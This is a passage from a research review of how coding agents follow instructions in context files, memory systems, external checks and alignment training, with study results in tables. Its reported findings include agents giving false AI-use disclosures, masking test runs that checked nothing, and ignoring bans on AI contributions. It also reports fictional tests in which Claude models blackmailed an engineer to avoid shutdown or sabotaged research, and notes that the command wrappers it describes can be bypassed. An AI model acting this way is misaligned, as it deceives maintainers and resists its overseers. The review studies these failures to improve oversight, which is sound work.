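An instruction can have a large effect and still fail often. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (May 2026) tested a context file that told Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With the rule at the top of a 250-line file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions.

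The full experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. It varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding ordinary comments inside functions. The table shows the percentage of functions in which Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 lines: 60.0; 100 lines: 65.2; 250 lines: 67.7; 500 lines: 64.0 |
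| Position of the rule | top: 67.7; a quarter down: 63.2; middle: 64.0; three quarters down: 64.0; bottom: 61.8 |
| Number of files | one: 67.7; two: 68.2; four: 61.7 |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | absent: 63.7; present: 64.1 |

None of the four features had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. These favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker, ruling out differences of more than about 6 points but not smaller ones.

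The results apply only within the range tested. A context file of 250 lines has two or three thousand tokens, so the results do not contradict the evidence that models use information less reliably in very long prompts. The rule was also a plain command that required no judgement. Whether agents follow a vaguer rule might depend more on its position and the surrounding text.

The task made a much larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page and in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. It wrote or changed a similar number of functions in both tasks, about 15 and 17.5 per session. Only one of the five tasks mainly involved changing existing code, so the experiment cannot show whether such work generally lowers compliance.

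Compliance also fell as a session went on. McMillan estimated that each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. If p₀ is the probability of compliance at some point in the session, the probability p after n more functions satisfies

p / (1 − p) = 0.944ⁿ × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

If an agent complies 90% of the time, its odds of complying are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. After ten more functions, the odds are 9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.06, or a probability of about 83.5%. The same change in odds has a larger effect on an agent that starts at 60%, reducing its compliance to about 46%.

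The real decline was much more uneven than this formula suggests. On a task that added a login system, compliance showed no overall downward trend. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 4.5% on the sidebar task and by 16.9% on the analytics page. At the 16.9% rate, ten functions would take compliance from 90% to about 59%. In half of the sessions where the agent missed at least one function, the first miss came by the fourth function. After that first miss, the agent still followed the rule in 55% of the later functions.

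Compliance also depended on the kind of code the agent was writing. On the analytics task, it fell from 98% early in the session to 66% and then 14% in component files (reusable parts of a page), but stayed high throughout in files for whole pages and layouts. Overall compliance recovered somewhat near the end of long sessions because agents were then writing more page and layout files.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication. The cause is unknown. The rule may lose influence as the context fills with code, or later functions may differ in some other way that makes the comment easier to omit. Each session consisted of a single request, whereas developers usually send many, and the agent's software may shorten the history between them.

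Newer models may do better. About a third of the sessions in this experiment had no omissions, compared with 78% of Claude Opus 5's sessions in a similar test by Tsuchida and colleagues. The two tests used different programming languages and tasks, so the newer model may not account for the whole gap.

### Rules that tell an agent to stop

Some open-source projects have responded to large amounts of AI-written code with rules for AI contributors. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, July 2026) tested four kinds of rule. One bans AI contributions, and the others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a particular step to a human. The test used 106 reported problems from 49 repositories. Each agent had to fix the problem and prepare a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project.

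Unlike the rules in the previous experiments, most of these were in files that the agent's software does not load, such as a guide for contributors. The agent could learn about them only by opening the right file, which it did in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). In 242 of the 248 runs where a rule was broken, the agent had never opened the file.

The researchers then tested agents that did not have to look for the rule. In one condition, they copied the rule word for word into AGENTS.md. In another, they let the agent finish and, if it had broken the rule, sent it one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its submission. Each table cell gives the percentage of runs that complied in three cases: unaided, with the rule quoted in AGENTS.md, and after the message.

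| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI contributions | 0 / 0 / 13 | 0 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 23 |
| Disclose AI use | 23 / 20 / 81 | 17 / 60 / 55 | 40 / 76 / 96 | 37 / 77 / 97 |
| Run the required checks | 54 / 46 / 97 | 4 / 8 / 100 | 92 / 92 / 100 | 42 / 42 / 90 |
| Leave a step to a human | 0 / not measured / 33 | 0 / not measured / 0 | 0 / not measured / 0 | 0 / not measured / 0 |

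Quoting the rule greatly increased disclosure for three of the four agents but hardly affected whether they ran the required checks. GPT-5.5 usually ran them with or without the rule, and GPT-5.3-Codex almost never did. The later message pointing out the omission worked much better, and GPT-5.3-Codex then ran the checks every time. An agent can therefore overlook a rule in its initial prompt but follow it after such a message.

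Agents' AI disclosures also need to be checked for accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes credited their work to Claude, a model from another company, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. These counted as violations, which is why GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% compliance even after the message.

The ban on AI contributions almost never stopped the agents. None declined to contribute without being shown the ban, and when AGENTS.md quoted it, only GPT-5.5 declined, in 3 of 30 runs. After a message quoted the ban and asked the agents to withdraw their work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew it in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

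Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily add a step to their work but resist undoing it. Training rewards a coding agent for completing tasks, and by that measure an agent fails if it stops because a project does not want its help. This would also explain why GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, was among the most reliable at running checks and the least willing to withdraw. The explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by training an agent with rewards for stopping when a rule requires it, then repeating the experiment.

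Agents do obey some prohibitions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models usually obeyed a ban on the function `eval()` when their memory program presented it clearly. An agent can follow that ban and still do the job another way, whereas a ban on AI contributions rules out the job itself and conflicts with what the user has just asked for.

The test may also overstate how often agents would disobey instructions in practice. It counted a pull request as submitted once the agent had prepared it, even though a developer could still have decided not to send it. The samples were small. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and the rule about leaving a step to a human was tested in only nine or ten runs per agent.

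### Outdated instructions

Following an instruction file can be wrong, because the code can change while the file stays the same. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites two measurements of how common this is. In 441 company repositories, developers had never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first adding them. In 356 public repositories, an automatic checker found that 23.0% had instruction files that appeared to refer to code that no longer existed.

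A study released in October used 40 small Python projects built so that the context file and the code disagreed. For example, the file specified `print` for messages, but every existing module used the logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice. Each feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Each kind of conflict was reversed in some projects, so a model's general preference for logging, say, could not explain the results.

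The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the two in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. It followed the file less than half the time for amounts of money and configuration. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

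This rate is much higher than the compliance that Voria and colleagues found in real projects. The agents here were newer, the projects had only three to eight modules, and every rule concerned a choice that the agent had to make to finish the feature. The scoring script also had to recognise only 16 known kinds of choice, whereas the study of real commits relied on thousands of automatically written checks.

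Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code places the context file in a user message, with an introduction that tells the model to follow it exactly. The model sees the existing code only as tool output, when it opens a file. Companies train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that hostile commands in a web page or document cannot take control of an agent. This training may also lead the model to give an outdated line in the context file priority over the code it once described correctly.

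To change this, the researchers added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices. Codex stopped rewriting existing modules, and the share of all runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

This result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because any clear statement about which source takes precedence might have worked, whatever the original cause. A stronger test would deliver the same rule once as an instruction and once as tool output. The sentence could also do harm in a case the study did not cover. If a team decides to move from `print` to logging and updates the file before the code, an agent given this sentence would keep using `print`.

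Outdated commands and file locations cause a different problem, because the agent soon discovers that they do not work. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, November 2026) tested three outdated lines from active projects. One gave a test command for a folder that had moved, one named the wrong file for a piece of code, and one described a procedure that used an old folder. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each line outdated, corrected or removed, in 732 runs overall.

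The agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the old folder from the procedure in 55 of 80, but they did not go to the wrong file location in any of 84 runs. The difference seems to lie in what each task required. Every fix for the first project ended with running the tests, so the agent needed a test command, while no task for the second project required the file that the outdated line named.

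The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had, so the success rate showed almost none of the damage. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per task with the outdated test command, compared with 5.8 with the correct one. The failure was also easy to miss because the agents shortened the command's output in a way that made the computer report success even though no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the finished fix tested nothing.

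Deleting the test command from the file did not restore the lost efficiency. Sonnet again needed about 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests. A correct command saved Sonnet about two calls per task. This exploratory comparison lends some support to Lulla and colleagues' finding that context files can save effort, but Haiku showed no clear saving. With the procedure removed, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs.

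Agents rarely passed on what they had learned. In 133 runs, they acted on an outdated line, and in 130 of these they soon found the right folder or ran the right tests. Only 21 of the final reports mentioned the mismatch, and none suggested correcting the file. No agent edited the context file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would start with the same outdated line.

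## Checks outside the model and rules trained into it

Instead of relying on a rule in the prompt, developers can enforce it with a program outside the model or train the model to follow it. A trained model may still break the rule, so a program is more dependable when it can recognise a breach. Training can also change behaviour in situations that no written rule covers, but research results differ on how widely its effects spread.

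### Where a check can act

Checks outside the model could help enforce the rule from the rate-limiting scenario, now worded as "every public endpoint is rate-limited". A linter, which examines code without running it, could look for endpoints without a rate limit. A test could start the application, send a burst of requests and confirm that the application refuses the later ones. A permission limit could prevent the agent from publishing code, so that a person has to approve each release. A program run before each tool call could reject the agent's command to publish until the code passes the linter and the test.

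Linters and tests only report a breach unless their failure blocks something, such as a commit or a release. Timing matters most for irreversible actions. A linter that runs on the finished code is too late if the agent has already deleted a database, so a rule against deleting databases needs a permission limit or a check before the command runs.

A check's report can also help the agent comply, because it arrives just after the mistake and identifies it. In the tests of rules for AI contributors, GPT-5.3-Codex almost never ran the required checks when the rule was in AGENTS.md, but it always ran them after a message pointed out that it had skipped them.

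Checks on actions also work when a model writes down little of its reasoning, which may leave monitors that read this reasoning with little to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

### From a sentence to a check

A program cannot test the sentence about endpoints as written, because the sentence does not define "public" or "rate-limited". Suppose the application is written in Python and uses decorators, which are lines above a function that change how the program treats it. The decorator `@app.post("/reset-password")` turns a function into an endpoint, `@login_required` restricts it to users who have logged in, and `@limiter.limit("5 per minute")` limits requests. If the team decides that "public" means "usable without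 logging in", a linter can apply the rule in three steps:

1. Parse each changed file into a syntax tree, which shows the decorators that belong to each function.
2. Select the endpoints that lack `@login_required`.
3. Report any of these that also lack `@limiter.limit`, and stop the commit.

This check would catch a password-reset endpoint without a limit. It would also make mistakes in both directions.

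| Code | Result of the check | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Password-reset endpoint with no limit | Blocked | Blocked |
| Endpoint created by a function call instead of a decorator, with no limit | Allowed | Blocked |
| Endpoint with a limit of a million requests per minute | Allowed | Blocked |
| Endpoint whose limit is set on a separate server in front of the application | Blocked | Allowed |
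| Status page that only machines on the company's own network can reach | Blocked | Allowed |

The test that sends a burst of requests would catch the two missed breaches if it covered every endpoint. It would still wrongly fail the fourth case unless it also included the separate server. Another solution is to give every endpoint in the application a limit by default and require developers to write explicit exemptions. The check then only has to find exemptions, which are easier for a person to review.

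Wrong blocks become a larger share of all blocks as agents improve. As an invented example, suppose a check reviews 1,000 changes, catching 90% of breaches and wrongly blocking 5% of correct changes.

| Changes that break the rule | Breaches caught | Breaches missed | Correct changes blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |

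In the first row, the check is worthwhile if a breach does more than half as much harm as a wrong block. In the second, a breach has to do at least 2.7 times as much harm. A check that was useful with a careless agent may do more harm than good with a better one, unless a breach is much more harmful than a wrong block.

### Turning a context file into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to write such checks from the rules in a context file, since writing them by hand takes time. The program first splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A model then rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense on its own. A coding agent writes the check, tries it on the project's code and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. Developers can edit or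 disable any check before using it.

For 12 Python projects, this produced 788 checks:

- 296 examine commands before they run. The program places a small wrapper script ahead of the real command, so when the agent types `npm`, the wrapper runs first and either refuses or passes the command on.
- 241 examine source code through its syntax tree, as in the rate-limiting example.
- 158 examine the project's structure, such as which modules import which others.
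- 93 concern design principles that need judgement. A language model assesses these, and they produce only warnings.

Sharma describes the system as a guardrail for well-intentioned agents, not as a security barrier. The wrappers can catch mistakes, but an agent could bypass a wrapper by giving the full path to the real program.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The projects in these tasks had no context files, so a model wrote one for each from the project's documentation and settings. The agent worked with the file alone, with comments from a second model (Claude Opus 4.5) that reviewed its work against the file, or with reports from the checks. It could receive either kind of feedback for up to five rounds.

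| | File alone | File and reviewing model | File and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results with no detected breach | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The same checks guided the agent and scored its work, so the 88.3% is not an independent measure of compliance. If a check implemented a rule incorrectly, the agent could raise its score by satisfying the incorrect version. The result shows that agents usually fix what a check reports. People would have to grade the final code to measure how often agents followed the written rules. The remaining breaches were all in source code rather than in commands or structure.

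The 50.3% for the reviewing model is also doubtful. The study reports identical figures from the executable checks and from the reviewing model's own verdicts on these results, with no breach in 151 of 300 and an average of 1.01 breaches. For the other two agents, the checks found no breach in 67% and 88% of results, while the reviewing model found no breach in only about 30%. Measures that differ this much are unlikely to match exactly, so the study may have counted the reviewing model's verdicts as results from the checks.

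The agent could still fix bugs with the checks in place. It solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the file alone, and failed 9 that it had solved with the file alone. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031), but not after a standard correction for the study's three comparisons.

When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, they reported 5,435 possible breaches. Human reviewers examined a sample of 384 and confirmed 82.8%, so about one report in six was a false alarm. This figure doesn't measure how many breaches the checks missed.

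The program deliberately reads ambiguous instructions strictly, which causes some wrong blocks. For example, "Use pnpm" makes it block the package managers npm, yarn and bun throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer will notice a wrong block and clarify the file, whereas nobody may notice a missed breach. This is reasonable when someone is available to correct the rule, but an agent working alone overnight could be stuck until morning or find a worse way around the block.

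### How many rules a program can check

Voria and colleagues' study of context files gives a rough idea of how many real instructions a program can check. They found 8,726 explicit instructions that told the agent to do something specific. Their automatic method produced an accepted checking program for 47% of these. Some of those programs were faulty, so probably about a third of the instructions ended up with a working check. A small model with 14 billion weights wrote the programs, so a stronger one would probably do better.

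Among instructions that leave evidence in a project's files, the method produced a program for 75.6% of those about configuration and 72.5% of those about architecture, but only 48.5% of those about security, where a breach can do the most damage.

Only 189 of the 767 instructions about building and running the software left any evidence in the files. A check that examines commands as the agent issues them, like ContextCov's wrappers, can cover many of these instructions.

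Other rules depend on text that a program cannot interpret. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes designs in which a model reads the text and a program applies the rule. Suppose a company accepts a contract only if someone with authority has signed it. The model extracts the signatory's name and quotes the passage it relied on. The program checks that the quotation appears word for word in the contract, looks the name up in a list of authorised people and decides. This prevents the model from inventing a passage or overriding the list, but the model could still misread a real passage.

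Handschuh and colleagues also recommend that the program record a failed model call separately from a negative answer. Otherwise, a request that timed out could look like a contract without a valid signature. Their guide to choosing a design includes cases where a model alone did at least as well as the combination, so dividing the work is not always worth the effort.

### Auditing memories and storing the results

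Some memory systems check the agent's work without blocking the agent. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a developer which memories a coding agent is about to use and, after each turn, whether the agent followed them. The system reviews the agent's work in a separate copy of the conversation and gives each memory one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped the work, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. The review does not rely on the agent's account, because an agent may claim to follow a rule while breaking it.

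In one example, a shop's memory contains a rule to store prices as whole cents. The agent charges a test order of $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250, and the audit marks the rule as violated. The developer can then click "Enforce this next run". Despite its name, the button only guarantees that the next prompt will include the rule. The agent then complies, but no program would have stopped it from writing 12.5 again.

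A study compared MemoSync with a shared memory file and with fully automatic memory. Each of 132 people built parts of two web applications with the same coding agent. Those using MemoSync earned 59.8% of the available points, compared with 51.1% for the memory file and 47.7% for automatic memory. They also judged more accurately how far the agent had applied each memory. On a five-point scale, their estimates were off by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.38 for the memory file and 0.42 for automatic memory.

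The audit may not explain the higher scores, because MemoSync also let people approve new memories and choose which ones to use. Agents applied the memories people wanted at a rate of at least 89.9% on the study's measure under all three conditions, which left little room for an audit to improve compliance. The audit may mainly help by showing people where to check the agent's work. In a separate week-long trial, it flagged a rule that one developer's agent had not followed, and the developer said the breach would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

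Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, apply checks to the memories themselves. After each task, a verifier model scores the agent's run on whether it completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether its actions were valid and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. For each criterion j, the verifier gives a probability pⱼ(v) to every score v from 1 to 5. The overall score is

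R = ¼ Σⱼ Σᵥ pⱼ(v) × (v − 1) / 4.

The last fraction converts scores of 1 to 5 to a scale from 0 to 1. If the verifier splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 on a criterion, the result is 0.875. A memory becomes active only if R is at least 0.70 and the verifier's confidence is at least 0.60. Since R is an average, a run with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20 would reach 0.725 and could pass even though its lesson hardly applies elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the system reviews a run again when the criteria disagree strongly or R is near the middle of the scale.

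MemGuard keeps the score and the confidence with each memory, and uses them later to rank search results, settle conflicts and archive old records. It stores lessons from failed runs as warnings, so that an agent does not mistake the failed steps for instructions. In all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, it did better than ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, by up to 7.9 points on web tasks and by 2.4 to 3.5 points on command-line and programming tasks. A version that used the scores only to decide what to store did worse than the full system in every combination. This design improves the advice the agent receives, but the advice is still text that the model may ignore.

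The word "enforce" can also describe a system that has no outside check. *Approaching LLM Alignment using Agents with RAG*, by Fliahin, Turuta and Turuta, describes a knowledge graph that enforces which relations a model may mention when it describes an image. The program retrieves the allowed relations and puts them into the prompt, and the agent compares its own answer with the graph. In a test on 50 images, a model judge scored how far the descriptions were based on the graph. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 5.9 to at most 7.7 out of 10, while its score for relevance fell from 8.5 to 5.8. A program that deleted from the descriptions every relation missing from the graph would have enforced the constraint. If an answer or action that breaks a rule still goes through, the rule is advisory.

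### Training a model to act as if the rule were in its prompt

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described an early way to move instructions from the prompt into the weights, called context distillation, in 2021. A model with the instructions c in its prompt gives each possible output x a probability p(x|c). Training adjusts a copy without the instructions until its probabilities q(x) match, by minimising

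D = Σ p(x|c) × ln(p(x|c) / q(x)).

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model adds rate limiting 90% of the time with the rule in its prompt and 30% of the time without it. D is then 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.79. Training moves the 30% towards 90%, not 100%, because the target is the model's behaviour with the prompt. Context distillation saves space in the prompt but also copies the model's failures to follow the text.

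Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, is another way to remove such failures. A model receives a safety policy and a request, and reasons about the policy before it answers. A second model, which can also read the policy, keeps only the good answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, with the policy removed from the prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the policy. The model learns to recall the relevant parts of the policy and apply them without seeing the text.

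Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how well different kinds of training carry over to new situations. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in the others it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 after further training on different sets of examples.

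| Training examples | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that discuss ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed the right action in a scenario much like the test, yet the rate fell by only 7 points. The researchers produced the answers in the third row by adding instructions to the prompt, then removed those instructions before training, as in context distillation. Those answers were more likely to explain why the AI acted as it did.

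The advice examples differ more from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on them produced about the same result as training on the largest set, using a twenty-eighth of the text. The researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, examples on the same subject gave a rate of 19%, hardly better than with no training.

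Training on a large set of texts about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training a model directly on scenarios like the test can also lower its score without fixing its behavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

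Lindsey, writing in December 2026, is less hopeful. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the May study's results for direct training. It also suggests that the success of the advice examples, which Kutasov and colleagues showed on older models and a limited set of tests, does not extend to alignment training in general.

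OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. The effect of Anthropic's documents lasted, possibly because they described one particular AI's character in detail, but nobody has tested both sets of documents on the same model.

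### Reasons in training and reasons in a prompt

Training examples that explained why an action is right worked better than examples that only showed the action, but adding a reason to a rule in the prompt did not reliably raise compliance. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

The prompt experiments tested whether an agent obeyed a rule, such as adding a marker comment to every function, in cases that the rule plainly covered. The command already contained everything the agent needed, so explaining the reason for it could add little. Kutasov and colleagues tested behaviour in scenarios that the advice examples never mentioned. A model that has learned why the example actions are correct may be able to work out what to do in those scenarios, whereas a model that has learned only the actions has nothing to copy.

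When a prompt gives the reason for a rule, the model reads one sentence that competes with everything else in the context. Training on thousands of examples instead teaches the model to produce explanations of its own, which changes how it responds even when no rule is present.

If this account is right, reasons in a prompt should help most when it is unclear what a rule covers. A developer who writes "limit requests to public endpoints, because attackers use them to guess passwords" gives the agent a reason to also limit a login page that only partners use. The prompt experiments did not test such cases.

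### Choosing between text, checks and training

Training by the model's developer suits general behavior that rarely changes. Most companies that use a commercial model cannot repeat that training for their own rules. Training also doesn't prevent every breach. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of cases, a million cases produce 10,000 breaches. A check that catches 90% of breaches would leave about 1,000, provided it is no worse at catching the breaches that training failed to prevent than at catching others.

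The methods in the table are judgements based on this evidence, since no study has compared all three on the same rules.

| Rule | Can a program detect a breach? | How often does the rule change? | Cost of a breach | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete customer data | Yes, before the command runs | Rarely | Very high and permanent | Permission limit |
| Every public endpoint is rate-limited | Mostly | Rarely | High | Check, with the rule also in the context file |
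| Use pnpm | Yes | Occasionally | Low | Text, or a check that explains the right command |
| Do not change the billing code this week | Yes, from the file's location | Weekly | Moderate | Text and a temporary permission limit |
| Show the USD symbol for this customer | Often | Often | Low | Retrieved text, or a check if amounts have a fixed format |
| Keep the code easy to read | No | Rarely | Low | Text and human review |
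| Ask when a request is unclear | Only with a model's judgement | Rarely | Moderate | Training for the habit, and text for exceptions |
| Do not deceive users | Only in part | Almost never | High | Training, with checks on risky actions |
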